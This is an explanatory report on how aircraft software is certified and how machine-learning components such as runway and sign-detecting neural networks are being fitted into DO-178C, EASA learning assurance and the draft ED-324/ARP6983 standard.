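# Safety assurance of machine learning in aviation and defence

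## How aircraft software is shown to be safe, and what a learned component changes

Safety assurance is the planned work of building justified confidence that a system meets its safety requirements. Aviation law requires the manufacturer of a new type of aircraft to show a regulator, with evidence, that the design is safe enough before an airline may fly it. The main civil regulators here are the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). Defence authorities do the same job for military aircraft and weapons.

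Safety assurance methods were developed for machinery, and then for software that programmers write line by line from written requirements. In machine learning, engineers instead collect examples of a task, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside a model until the model reproduces the examples well. A learned component is a part of a system that gets its behaviour this way, together with the data processing it needs to run. Manufacturers want learned components for tasks that nobody knows how to write as rules, such as picking out a runway in a blurred camera image, and sometimes because a trained model runs faster than the calculation it replaces.

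Much of the established evidence for software safety does not apply to learned components. Engineers have tried to supply the missing evidence through new development standards, statistics, mathematical proof, monitors that check the component in flight, simulation, flight trials and operating records. Following an ordinary function through the existing process first helps show what is missing.

### From hazard to probability target

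An aircraft manufacturer begins with a hazard assessment, usually following ARP4761A, a guide from the standards body SAE International. Engineers ask how each function could fail and how that would affect the aircraft and the people in it. For example, a landing-gear horn, which warns pilots who are about to land with the wheels up, might fail to sound or give a false warning.

Engineers then classify each failure by its effects, using the classes in the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular for large aeroplanes. A minor failure slightly reduces safety margins or slightly adds to the crew's work. A major failure significantly reduces margins and may injure someone. A hazardous failure reduces margins by a large amount, overloads the crew so badly that nobody can rely on them, or seriously injures or kills a small number of people other than the crew. A catastrophic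 failure kills two or more people, usually with the loss of the aeroplane. Suppose the engineers judge a false alarm to be minor and a silent horn to be only major, because the pilots still have indicator lights and a checklist.

The class determines how rare the failure has to be, as an average per flight hour over the life of the fleet: on the order of 10<sup>-3</sup> or less for minor failures, 10<sup>-5</sup> for major, 10<sup>-7</sup> for hazardous and 10<sup>-9</sup> for catastrophic. The FAA does not ask for a calculation for minor failures. For catastrophic ones, it also requires that no single failure can cause them, however unlikely that failure is.

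*New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) reconstructs the origin of the one-in-a-billion figure. It assumes 100 aircraft of one type, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, for a total of about 10<sup>7</sup> hours. Each aircraft has ten systems, and each system has ten potentially catastrophic failures. If none of these hundred failures is to occur in the life of the fleet, each can have a rate of at most about 10<sup>-9</sup> per hour. A second calculation gives the same number from the accident record of an earlier generation of aircraft, which had about one serious accident per million hours, a tenth of them due to systems. Fleets now include thousands of aircraft, so the original assumptions no longer hold, but the target remains the same.

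### Why software gets a level and no failure rate

Engineers can estimate how often a hydraulic pump wears out by running many pumps for a long time. They can then put that failure rate into a fault tree, a diagram that combines the failures of parts into the probability of a system failure. Software does not wear out, and its failures come from mistakes that are in the code from the first day. A mistake has no effect until a particular input triggers it, and then every copy that receives that input fails in the same way. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) quotes an explicit warning in DO-178C, the standard for civil airborne software, against quantifying the likelihood of a software error in the way engineers quantify random hardware failures.

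Testing alone cannot show that a complex aircraft system is safe enough. Engineers can test a simple device in every state, but the FAA explains that for a complex one they may be unable to list all the states, or the number of tests may be impractical. No test programme lasts long enough to measure a failure rate of one in a billion hours. The regulator therefore accepts development assurance instead, which is systematic work to find and correct errors in requirements, design and implementation, with more rigour where the consequences of failure are worse.

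The development assurance level (DAL), from A to E, measures rigour. Under ARP4754B, the SAE guide to developing aircraft and their systems, engineers first assign a level to the function, based on its worst failure, and then to each piece of hardware and software that performs it. Backups and other design features can affect the levels assigned to the hardware and software. DO-178C then lists the objectives that software at a given level must meet. The table shows the number of objectives for each level, taken from *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (Umer, 2025), beside the FAA's targets.

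| Worst failure | Target per flight hour | Level | Objectives | Code coverage that tests must reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 10<sup>-9</sup> | A | 71 | Modified condition/decision |
| Hazardous | 10<sup>-7</sup> | B | 69 | Decision |
| Major | 10<sup>-5</sup> | C | 62 | Statement |
| Minor | 10<sup>-3</sup> | D | 26 | None |
| No safety effect | None | E | 0 | None |

Because the failure to guard against is major, the horn's software starts at level C and has 62 objectives to meet. An objective is a result the developer must be able to show, for example that the software requirements comply with the system requirements, or that tests cover every high-level requirement. The FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014) lists the ten tables of objectives, which run from planning through design, coding and testing to configuration management (tracking which version of everything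 is in use) and dealings with the regulator. Some objectives need independence, which means that the person who checks an item cannot be the person who produced it (Ansys, *What is DO-178C*).

The targets in this arrangement are failure rates, but the objectives are all about correctness, and a higher level has more of them. Rushby calls this a conundrum, because it is not obvious why more evidence of correctness should mean fewer failures per hour.

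His answer, which builds on earlier work by other researchers, is that the real claim for such software is perfection, in the sense that it will never cause a safety failure however long it runs. Nobody can be sure of that, but one can believe it more strongly of level A software than of level B. The chance of failure is then at most the product of two numbers:

P(software fails) ≤ P(software is imperfect) × P(it fails, given that it is imperfect)

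Nuclear regulators assume the software is imperfect and ask for extensive random testing to show that it is still unlikely to fail. Aircraft regulators in effect assume that any imperfect software will fail, so they rely entirely on evidence that the software is unlikely to be imperfect. Rushby doubts that this process really achieves a failure rate of 10<sup>-9</sup> per hour. Judging from incidents in which software played a part, he puts the actual rate for recent aircraft software at perhaps 10<sup>-7</sup> per hour or worse. He also thinks that the heavy testing of whole aircraft, which doesn't count as evidence under the standard, probably contributes to the safety achieved.

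Leaving software out of reliability calculations can also direct money to the wrong part of a system. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) illustrates this with a small fault tree, in which a system fails if part C fails, or if software A and its mechanical backup B both fail. B fails at a rate of 10<sup>-2</sup> and C at 10<sup>-5</sup>. An analyst who treats A as almost perfect will conclude that C is the most likely cause of system failure. But if the evidence for A supports a failure rate no better than 10<sup>-2</sup>, A and B fail together at about 10<sup>-4</sup>, ten times as often as C, and the money should go to improving that pair.

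Military programmes use related processes under different authorities. For example, DASA, the Australian defence aviation safety authority, uses DALs from ARP4754A within its own system safety programme. The US Department of Defense has its own standard, MIL-STD-882E, which also rules out using historical data to estimate the failure probability of a single software function.

### Requirements, traces and coverage

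At the level of code, the process depends on written requirements, links from each requirement to the code, and tests. Suppose a simplified requirement is to sound the landing-gear warning horn when the gear is not locked down and either the aircraft is below 500 feet or the flaps are in the landing position. The code is then a single decision, "if gear unlocked and (low or flaps set), sound the horn".

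Traceability means that an auditor can follow a link from the requirement to these lines of code and to the tests, and back again. The auditor follows the link forward to confirm that the programmer left nothing out, and backward to confirm that the programmer added nothing that wasn't required.

Engineers write the tests from the requirement, without looking at the code, and then measure how much of the code the tests executed. This second step is structural coverage. Four tests are enough to show the grades of it:

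| Test | Gear unlocked | Below 500 feet | Flaps set | Horn should |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Sound |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | Stay silent |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | Stay silent |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Sound |

Test 1 alone executes every statement, which is enough for level C. Tests 1 and 2 together make the decision come out both true and false, which satisfies level B. Code that read the flap switch backwards would still pass both tests. Level A requires modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which means that each condition needs a pair of tests in which only that condition changes and the result changes with it. Tests 1 and 2 do this for the gear, tests 1 and 3 for the height, and tests 3 and 4 for the flaps, and the code with the backwards flap switch would fail test 3.

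Measuring coverage also reveals code that should not be there. If a developer leaves in a few lines that mute the horn during factory checks, no test written from the requirement will reach them, and the measurement will show the gap. *Functional Requirements-Based Automated Testing for Avionics* (2017) explains that such a gap indicates either a missing requirement or behaviour that nobody specified. According to Rushby, another purpose of MC/DC is to force people to write detailed requirements, because tests based on the requirements can reach every branch of the code only if the requirements are about as detailed as the code.

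In 2011 Rushby wrote that no crash in passenger service had been attributed to software error. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft have since crashed, in 2018 and 2019, after flight-control software pushed the nose down in response to one faulty sensor. Rushby also found that essentially all failures of flight software came from wrong requirements and none from programming mistakes. This suggests that the assurance process is very good at making code match its requirements but weaker at getting the requirements right. That weakness matters a great deal for learned components, where data take the place of requirements.

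### What a neural network is

Most of the work on learned components concerns neural networks, which do a large amount of simple arithmetic in layers. Each unit, or neuron, multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results, and passes the sum on, often after replacing a negative sum with zero. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) gives the standard vocabulary. In training, an algorithm uses the training data to set the weights. Test data are examples kept out of training to measure how well the network handles new cases. Inference is the use of the trained network on new inputs, such as images from a camera in flight.

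Engineers can freeze a model's weights before the aircraft enters service, or let them keep changing in operation. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* calls the first kind "learned" AI and the second "learning" AI. A learned system stays as it was when the regulator approved it. Its maker may use data collected in service to train a better version, but each new version has to go through assurance again. A learning system can come to differ from the version the regulator examined, and the FAA treats it as a subject for research. *AFE 87*, an earlier industry study for a group that included Airbus, Boeing, NASA and the FAA, reported that first uses in commercial aviation would be limited to systems that do not learn after entering service (Redman, Ward and Carrico, 2020).

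A frozen neural network is a fixed formula that gives the same output for the same input every time, provided the hardware does its arithmetic in the same way. The common objection that neural networks are random, and therefore have no place in an aircraft, is wrong for such a network. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, of the helicopter makers Leonardo and Airbus and the avionics firm Collins Aerospace, describe the outputs as "neither random nor unpredictable". The FAA uses the terms inconsistently, defining learned AI as a fixed and deterministic algorithm and a few pages later referring to "the stochastic nature of AI". Chance does play a part, because training usually starts from random weights and nobody controls which inputs the network will meet in use. An error rate of one in a thousand means that the network is wrong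 on about a thousandth of the inputs it meets, and it will be wrong on those same inputs every time.

### Where the fit breaks

The horn is simple enough for a network of one neuron. Write 1 for yes and 0 for no, and compute

score = 2 × (gear unlocked) + 1 × (below 500 feet) + 1 × (flaps set) − 2.5

with the horn sounding when the score is above zero. This gives the right answer for all eight combinations of inputs. Bezzecchi and colleagues list five places where learned components clash with the existing standards, and all five show up even here.

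A learned component can take its requirements from examples instead of a written rule. Suppose nobody wrote down the rule for the horn, and the weights came from recorded flights in which no one ever flew above 500 feet with the gear up and the flaps set for landing. Training could then settle on weights of 2, 1 and 0. That network ignores the flaps completely, yet it is right on every case in the recordings. It could have learned the flaps requirement only from the examples, and the one that would have shown it was missing. One could at least write out the rule for the horn, but this is much harder for vision, and Redman and colleagues ask what the specification for recognising a pedestrian would even be. They conclude that a training set is not an adequate substitute for a specification.

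Traceability is lost next. With three weights, a reader can see that the zero belongs to the flaps. In a network with thousands of weights in several layers, each weight slightly affects almost every output, and no one can say which requirement it serves. The FAA describes the links between requirements and implementation as "broken" at this point. An engineer can still check that the code computes the network correctly, but cannot trace the network itself back to the aircraft's requirements.

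With a neural network, a developer can easily meet the structural coverage objective and learn almost nothing from it. The code for the one-neuron horn is a line of arithmetic and a comparison, so any input, even three zeros, executes all of it. The good network and the one that ignores the flaps have identical code and differ only in one number in a table. Test 1 gives 100% statement coverage of both, and both pass it. Larger networks do contain a branch, which replaces negative sums with zero, but the same few lines run for every neuron. A single input will normally make some sums positive and others negative, and so exercise both sides of the branch. Dmitriev and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which one randomly chosen test input covered 100% of the code.

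The fourth clash concerns untested inputs. The faulty horn fails on exactly one of eight input combinations, but its test score is perfect if the test data come from the same recordings as the training data. Anyone can check all eight combinations, but a grey image of only 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, has about 10<sup>24,000</sup> possible versions. Conventional software also has untested inputs, but an engineer can read the decisions in the code and see which inputs they treat alike. With a network, the engineer has to argue that good performance on the available data will carry over to new data from the same conditions (generalisation), and has to deal separately with conditions that the data never covered.

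Finally, a network's behaviour can change when it is moved to the aircraft. Engineers train networks on powerful computers and run them on small avionics processors, often after rounding the weights to save memory. If they round the −2.5 in the good network to −3, the horn sounds only when the aircraft is low and the flaps are set as well. The rounding has turned an "or" into an "and" without changing the training data or the logic of the code. Conventional software also moves between machines, and DO-178C already has objectives for checking it on the target computer. But a rounding error can change what a network does without leaving anything for a reviewer to notice.

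These clashes also affect the system around the component. Aircraft designers commonly run the same software on two or three computers, so that the function survives if one breaks. Redman and colleagues point out that this protects against hardware failures but assumes the software itself is good enough. Two computers running the same frozen network will make the same mistake on the same image.

In Rushby's product of two numbers, the first number, the probability that the software is imperfect, is 1 for a vision network with a measured error rate, because the network is known to be imperfect. The argument that aviation has relied on for its software is therefore no longer available. The safety case must rest on the second number, the frequency of failure, and on whatever the rest of the system can do to keep a failure from causing harm. This is closer to how nuclear regulators think, though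 the targets can be far more demanding than theirs.

The industry has kept its existing assurance process despite these difficulties. The FAA expects its current rules on what a system must achieve to be adequate for learned AI, and sees the problem in the guidance on how to show that a system achieves it. Redman and colleagues judged the current guidance necessary but insufficient. A joint committee of SAE International and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, examined the standards in more detail in a Statement of Concerns, numbered AIR6988 and ER-022. The American edition, *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, was published on 30 April 2021. It reviews the software, hardware and system standards for compatibility with machine learning and outlines what a new standard would have to contain. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the committee concluded that traditional development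 assurance cannot give enough confidence on its own. The committee went on to draft the missing standard, ED-324/ARP6983.

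## Attempts to meet the existing software standard with a neural network

While the committee drafted its new standard, two groups tried to take a neural network through the existing process. Researchers at the Technical University of Munich and NASA's Ames Research Center built a Runway Sign Classifier, which finds airport signs in camera images, and checked it against DO-178C one objective at a time. Collins Aerospace negotiated with the FAA over what evidence the agency would accept for a network that advises pilots on cruising altitude. Both groups began at level D, which covers software whose failure would have only minor effects.

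### The sign classifier at level D

DO-178C divides software requirements into two layers. High-level requirements state what the software must do, for example when the landing-gear horn must sound. Low-level requirements describe the design in enough detail to write code directly from them. At levels A to C, the developer must verify both layers and trace one to the other. At level D, the objectives for low-level requirements do not apply, and the developer mainly has to show that the finished program meets the high-level requirements.

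Dmitriev and colleagues built their workflow on this difference. Engineers train the network before software development starts, freeze it, and give it to the programmers as low-level requirements. A network is a long list of multiplications and additions, so a programmer can write code directly from it. There is a precedent in DO-331, the DO-178C supplement on model-based development, which allows engineers to use an executable diagram of a control system as low-level requirements. Because the network is in this layer, engineers working to level D don't have to trace its weights, review its logic or show that tests cover it.

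The high-level layer at first consisted of ordinary written requirements. When the researchers built the classifier in *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022), they added the training dataset to this layer, on the grounds that the data directly define what the network does.

The level D version reads signs aloud during taxiing to the pilot, who can also see them and stays in full control of the aircraft. Under the written requirements, the system must recognise signs less than 75 metres away with a precision of at least 95%, though the researchers say they chose such numbers arbitrarily. They used a flight simulator, FlightGear, to generate about 1,000 images of signs at four airports, and kept 500. They used 55% of these for training, 15% for tuning and 30% for testing. They also labelled about 50 real frames from sources such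 as YouTube videos of taxiing aircraft. The network, a compact object detector called YOLOv2, draws a box round each sign and labels it as an instruction or information.

The rest was close to ordinary practice. Reviewers checked the training images against the written requirements, as they would check a requirements document. The researchers sorted the test images into folders named after the requirements, so reviewers could see that each requirement had a test. To meet the robustness objective, they included images in poor light and images of text on objects other than signs. The network found more than 99% of the signs in the real and simulated test images combined.

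In a talk to the standards committee, *Machine-Learning for Safety Critical Airborne Applications*, Schumann described all level D objectives as "satisfied or justified". The comparison covered 11 development and verification objectives, but the researchers left three out of the study: defining the software architecture, loading the program onto the target computer, and testing it there. They argued that a single network needs no further breakdown into components, and that work on the target computer is the same as for any other software. The second argument is doubtful, because rounding on a small processor can change a network's behaviour, and tests on a PC would not reveal the change. The project was also not tied to a specific aircraft, so it had no formal safety assessment.

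The 99% figure is weaker evidence than it would be for ordinary software. The network at first did worse on the test images than on the tuning images, so the researchers studied its failures, corrected the causes (mostly too few training images of some condition, and badly placed boxes in the simulated data) and tested it again until it passed. This is normal debugging for ordinary software, but a network's test score predicts its performance on new images only if the test images had no influence on training. Here, the researchers used failures on the test images to guide training. There were also few real images. A network that misses one sign in twenty, the worst that the requirement allows, would detect 50 signs without a miss about 8% of the time.

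### Two networks for level C

The next version detects signs such as "do not enter". If the aircraft is about to pass one, the system warns the crew. If they do not react, it applies the brakes, though the pilot can override it. The researchers placed this version at level C.

At level C the objectives for low-level requirements apply, and a network cannot meet several of them. The solution in *Towards Design Assurance Level C for Machine-Learning Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) is to change the system around the network. ARP4754 allows two independent parts to share a function, with each part one level below it, because an error in one part should then no longer be enough to cause the failure. Two networks at level D can therefore support a function at level C, provided they are different enough. Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues, in *Runway Sign Classifier*,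 built such a pair:

| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Design | YOLOv2, which finds and labels signs in one pass | Faster R-CNN, which first proposes regions and then classifies them |
| Layers in the main part | 19 | 50 |
| Source of images | FlightGear simulator | X-Plane simulator |
| Programming environment | MATLAB | Python |
| Developer | One person or group | Different people |

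The requirements also called for different processors, but the researchers tested the networks only as models and did not put them on aircraft hardware.

A monitor compares the two results. If both networks report the same kind of sign in roughly the same place, the monitor passes on the first network's answer. Otherwise it marks the output as invalid. It measures agreement about the place by intersection over union (IoU):

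IoU = area covered by both boxes ÷ area covered by at least one box

Scores range from 0 for boxes that don't overlap to 1 for identical boxes. The researchers set the passing threshold at 0.32, which is lenient because two boxes of equal size still score 0.33 when one is shifted sideways by half its width.

They chose 0.32 to keep the system's availability above 95%, so that the monitor would block fewer than one output in twenty. They based this choice on the overlaps they measured on FlightGear test images. The paper gives these overlaps a mean of 0.66 and a standard deviation of 0.54, which must be a mistake, since values between 0 and 1 with that mean cannot have a standard deviation above about 0.47.

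The threshold therefore reflects how often the system should give an answer. The safety argument depends instead on the share of wrong answers that get past the monitor because both networks make the same mistake, and the paper does not report this share. Two networks can fail on the same difficult image no matter how differently they are built. Blocking an output can also be unsafe. If only one network detects a "do not enter" sign, the monitor blocks the warning, and the pilot still has to notice the sign.

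The paper also reports an average precision of 100%, but this is for Faster R-CNN alone on simulated images. It does not measure the performance of the pair of networks with their monitor. The paper gives neither the number of test images nor any results on real images. It is unclear whether the figure accounts for missed signs. The level D study used "precision" to mean the share of signs that the network found, whereas the term usually means the share of detections that are correct.

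The researchers then analysed 23 objectives that apply at level C but not at level D, leaving out those on source code. They count 14 as met directly, four as met by testing the model in place of the final program, and five as justified by the architecture. Their table gives the architectural justification for only four of those five. They left the fifth, which concerns how data and control pass between components, to conventional methods.

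The four objectives that rest on the architecture ask the developer to:

- report to the safety engineers any low-level requirement that does not come from a higher one
- trace the low-level requirements to the high-level ones
- show that tests cover the low-level requirements
- show that tests execute every statement of the code.

All four help an auditor find behaviour that was not asked for. Nobody can search the sign classifier for such behaviour, and the protection against it is the comparison between the two networks.

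### The cruise-altitude function and its Issue Paper

Collins Aerospace chose an easier problem, a Recommended Cruise Level function that suggests the best altitude to the pilot, who decides whether to follow the advice. A conventional algorithm can do the same job but needs a lot of computing, so Collins used a small neural network in its place. Having the original algorithm as a reference, which nobody has for runway signs, helps a great deal with assurance because engineers can in principle run it on any input and compare its answer with the network's.

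Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works at Collins, describe how the company approached the FAA. Collins first submitted a white paper with three kinds of information:

- the network's design and intended use, including its operational design domain, which is the set of conditions in which it is meant to work
- the training data, how engineers collected and selected them, and the training procedure with its tools and settings
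- test results showing that the trained network met its requirements for accuracy and reliability.

The two sides then agreed on how this evidence could show compliance with the rules, and the FAA recorded the agreement in an approved Issue Paper, SP06883WI-Q. The agency uses Issue Papers to settle, case by case, certification questions that existing guidance does not cover. This one applies to several Technical Standard Orders, the FAA's minimum performance standards for particular types of equipment. The network was only one part of a larger piece of software, but the FAA did not accept that as a reason to relax its assurance demands.

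The process was slow for such a modest function. Kyle Ford of Collins said the company had worked with the FAA for over a year, according to *Certifying the Future*, a report on a conference panel (Evans, 2025). He said the function offered no new capability and that "the goal was to test the certification path itself".

The Issue Paper establishes that the FAA will accept some set of evidence for a neural network at level D, but an agreed means of compliance is only a plan for approval. Neither account says that the FAA has approved equipment containing the function, or that an aircraft has flown with it. Both also omit the size of the network, the accuracy that Collins had to show and the results it obtained, so outsiders cannot judge how demanding the agreed evidence is.

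Collins also differs from the Munich and NASA researchers in how it treats the existing standard's objectives. In slides, Collins Aerospace (2023) called the traceability objectives "irrelevant" for machine learning and also rejected structural coverage measurements. An Issue Paper allows an applicant to argue this and offer other evidence. The sign classifier's developers kept the standard's vocabulary but redefined some of its terms.

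### Can a dataset be a requirement?

In conventional development, programmers build from a requirement, and testers use it as an independent check on the result. A training dataset also determines what the training procedure produces, but it is much less useful as a check, because someone who looks only at the data cannot see what is missing from them. For example, the landing-gear network's output matched every recorded flight in its training data, even though the network ignored the flaps.

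The sign classifier has a gap of this kind. The level C study kept the earlier written requirements unchanged, including the one to recognise signs less than 75 metres away, but its new dataset requirements specify images taken between 10 and 16 metres from the sign. The researchers wrote a tool that links each image to the data requirements and charts how well the images cover them. That chart could show full coverage even if there were no images from most of the 75-metre range. Readers can spot the mismatch only because the 75-metre requirement was also written down.

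The researchers can reasonably reply that they never relied on the dataset alone. They kept the written requirements, reviewed the data against them and tested the network against them. They acknowledge that nobody can trace a network's weights or measure how well tests cover its behaviour, which is why they began at level D and added a second network for level C. They can also point out that networks get no special treatment at level D, since the standard does not require verification of the low-level requirements of conventional level D software either.

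This reply mostly succeeds for level D, but testing a network provides less assurance than testing written code, where one test can represent all the inputs that the code treats alike. Dmitriev and colleagues concede that choosing tests this way is "not practical" for learned systems. They made sure that at least one real image covered each requirement, but a network that reads a sign correctly in one image may still misread it in slightly different light.

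The precedent from model-based development is only partly convincing, for a similar reason. Engineers can run both a control diagram and a neural network on test data before anyone writes the final code. But a reviewer can ask why an engineer put each block in the diagram, and can't ask the same about the network's individual weights because nobody chose them.

At level C, the meaning departs further from the one used for conventional software. Level C normally means that someone has searched the design and code for behaviour that nobody requested, whereas for the sign classifier it means that two networks usually agree on simulated images.

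### Why the approach stops at level C

The ARP4754 rule that made level C reachable does not make level B or A reachable. Two independent parts that share a level B function must each reach level C, and two that share a level A function must each reach level B. A single network has reached only level D, because nobody can trace it to its requirements, and adding a second network does not make either one easier to trace.

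Functions at the higher levels also tend to rely less on a pilot to catch errors. The most ambitious version of the sign classifier would guide a fully autonomous aircraft along the taxiways, at level A or B, but the researchers left it for future work. A monitor that blocks up to one output in twenty is tolerable when a pilot is looking out of the window, but an autonomous aircraft would need another source of the same information.

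Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will not at first accept learned components at level A or B, and that the committee had not agreed on guidance for those levels. They add that EASA does not allow a lower level for a learned component simply because it is part of a larger system. Read strictly, that would rule out treating the two sign networks as level D items inside a level C function, which would limit the approach to level D in Europe.

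*DEM* (2024), which proposes a method for certifying a network's outputs, noted that earlier work had discussed levels D and C but had not reached level A. The FAA's *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026) attempts level A and bases its case on Overarching Properties, a short set of general properties meant as an alternative to the objectives of DO-178C.

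## New civil aviation rules for learned components

DO-178C has no objectives for collecting data or training a model, so the sign classifier's developers had to fit those activities under headings meant for something else. EASA and the joint SAE and EUROCAE committee are now writing objectives for data collection and training, which they call learning assurance. Issue 02 of EASA's *Concept Paper*, a guidance document from March 2024, defines learning assurance as planned, systematic work to show that the developer has found and corrected the errors in a data-driven learning process. With those errors corrected, the component must meet its requirements at a specified level of performance, generalise to new data and cope with disturbed inputs.

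Learning assurance supplements the existing standards. Engineers still follow ARP4754B for the system and DO-178C for the code, and the new objectives cover the work in between, from the data to the trained model. The FAA also takes part in the committee but has objected that the draft standard focuses on how a company develops a network and too little on the network installed in the aircraft.

### The W-shaped life cycle

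Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V. The left arm runs down from aircraft requirements to code, and the right arm runs back up through tests of the code, the system and the aircraft. For a learned component, EASA and the committee use two connected Vs, which make a W. In the first V, engineers work from the component's requirements through the data to training, then verify the trained model. In the second, they put the model on the aircraft's computer and verify it there.

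Suppose a manufacturer wants a runway finder for a small passenger aircraft. A camera in the nose films the approach, a neural network marks the four corners of the runway in each image, and a display shows the pilot how far the aircraft is from the centreline. The safety assessment puts the function at level C. EASA and the company Daedalean have applied EASA's guidance to a similar system.

The first step is to write the component's requirements, which state how accurately the network must place the corners, how the component will detect images it was not built for, and what it will record for later investigations.

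EASA also asks engineers for two descriptions of the conditions of use. The operational domain covers the whole system and might include daylight approaches to paved runways with at least 5 km of visibility. The operational design domain covers the learned component and adds conditions that matter only to the network, such as image brightness, contrast and blur from vibration. The component's range can be narrower than the system's. If the network performs badly in haze, engineers might restrict it to visibility of at least 8 km, and the rest of the system must then work without it between 5 and 8 km. Occasionally the component's range is wider, because training on more than the required conditions can improve a model. The range for one condition can also depend on another. For example, the greatest distance at which the network must find a runway might shrink as visibility falls.

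Engineers will later judge the data against this description, so anything it leaves out can easily be missing from the data too. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), from the German Aerospace Center, sets out a procedure for writing the description. The researchers tried it on a collision-avoidance system that uses neural networks, and the resulting description was more detailed than others of the same use. A more detailed description can reveal gaps in a dataset that looks complete against a coarser one.

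#### Data

Before collecting images, engineers write data quality requirements. These cover the data's origin, accuracy, resolution and labelling, how the data are protected against corruption, and whether they are complete and representative of the design domain. Completeness is difficult to achieve even for a simple function. If the runway finder's domain has eight parameters and engineers divide each into five ranges, there are 5<sup>8</sup>, or 390,625, combinations, and collecting ten images of each would require almost four million images.

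Engineers then divide the data into three independent sets. They train the network on the first, use the second (the validation set) to compare versions, and keep the third for the final test. For the runway finder, splitting the images by airport would keep near-copies of training images out of the test set. A random split would put many in the test set, because a camera takes many images per second and consecutive ones are nearly identical.

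EASA suggests it could accept some overlap between the training and test data for components of low criticality. Overlap makes a component look more accurate than it is. Suppose the network misplaces the corners in 5% of new images but never in images it was trained on. If a fifth of the test images were also in the training data, the measured error rate would be only 4%.

#### Training and verification of the model

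Engineers next choose a type of network, train it and compare versions on the validation set. They record the data, settings and software they used, so that an auditor can see exactly how they produced the final model. They do not have to prove that the training software is reliable unless they want to use its reliability as evidence. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA prefers engineers to rely as little as possible on the training environment and to concentrate on checking the frozen model.

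That check uses the third dataset. Engineers measure the network's accuracy against its requirements and test its robustness, for example by adding noise to the images. EASA also asks for generalisation bounds, which are limits on how much worse the network could do on new data. It expects engineers to repeat this part of the life cycle several times. If they use failures on the test set to improve the network, as the sign classifier's developers did, they need fresh images for the next final test.

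*Formulating an Engineering Framework for Future AI Certification in Aviation* (2025) reports criticism that engineers can verify some of EASA's objectives only by experiment and others not at all. EASA concedes that current technology may not be able to meet some of the objectives. When nobody can understand a network's inner workings well enough, EASA's guidance calls for additional safety measures to deal with the remaining risk.

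#### Implementation and verification on the target

The second V begins when engineers convert the frozen network into software for the aircraft. They may round its weights or rearrange its calculations to suit a small processor. They have to document each change and show that it does not degrade the network's behaviour. Programmers then write code from the network's description, following DO-178C as usual, and hardware engineers follow its hardware equivalent, DO-254.

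Ordinary software tests can show that the code carries out the described calculation, but not that the runway finder still finds runways as well as the trained network did. The draft standard therefore requires engineers to compare the network with the original trained version after building it into the system or the larger software. They could run the same test images through the original network and the version on the avionics computer, and measure the distance between the runway corners the two versions find.

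If the manufacturer later changes the processor, it must identify the affected objectives and meet them again. The final tests cover the whole system, with the camera, network and display working together.

### The draft standard, ED-324/ARP6983

The committee is putting this life cycle into a standard that EUROCAE will publish as ED-324 and SAE as ARP6983. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes it as the first international standard of its kind. Regulators could recognise it as a means of compliance, as they did with DO-178C, and manufacturers could then follow one process in both Europe and the United States.

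The standard applies to a "machine-learning constituent", the committee's term for a learned component. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides for a meeting with the FAA, defines it as one or more models and the data processing needed to run them, which engineers treat as a single unit for assurance. The runway finder's constituent would include the software that crops the camera image and the code that turns the four corners into a distance from the centreline. An error of a few pixels in the cropping would shift every runway on the display even if the network worked perfectly, so it makes sense to assure these parts together.

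The first issue covers models that engineers train on labelled examples and freeze before use. It applies to crewed and uncrewed aircraft and to air traffic systems, up to level C for airborne components. It leaves out human factors and information security. For air traffic systems, the draft extends to software assurance level 2, which Issue 02 of EASA's Concept Paper initially excludes.

According to the slides, a deployed model is software and is "either correct and qualified" or incorrect and not qualified. They also equate safety in machine learning with performance at set thresholds. These statements are consistent only if "correct" means that the model makes few enough errors, whereas conventional software is correct if it meets its requirements on every input.

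The standard, ED-324, is late. An older version of EUROCAE's *WG-114* page gave a target of 31 December 2025. SAE's first ballot on the draft ended in April 2025 and produced about 1,800 comments. By August 2025, when EUROCAE opened its own public consultation, the committee was aiming for June 2026. As of early December 2026, EUROCAE's page still lists the standard as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026.

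Even if the committee meets that date, it does not plan to publish the accompanying use cases and supporting information until the end of June 2027, so the first companies to apply the standard would have to work without them. The committee has the same target date for a study of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards.

Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the delay was the main concern for EASA, which wants to use the standard in its own rulemaking. EASA will recognise the standard only if it continues to cover both aircraft and air traffic systems, keeps its full technical scope, and reflects a wide range of industry practice.

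### EASA's rules and the EU AI Act

EASA adjusts its objectives to two things, the development assurance level and the authority that people give to the system. It describes authority on a separate scale of AI levels, which the runway finder could climb without any change to its network:

| AI level | Division of work | Possible version of the runway finder |
|---|---|---|
| 1, assistance | The system informs or advises, and the pilot decides and acts | Shows the distance from the centreline |
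| 2, human-AI teaming | The system can choose and carry out actions, and the pilot oversees it and can override it | Steers towards the centreline while the pilot watches |
| 3A, advanced automation | The system decides and acts, and a person monitors it remotely | Lands a cargo drone with a remote supervisor |
| 3B, advanced automation | The system decides and acts without a person | Lands the drone with nobody supervising |

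In a later summary for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) adds a Level 0 for systems that process information without any link to decisions.

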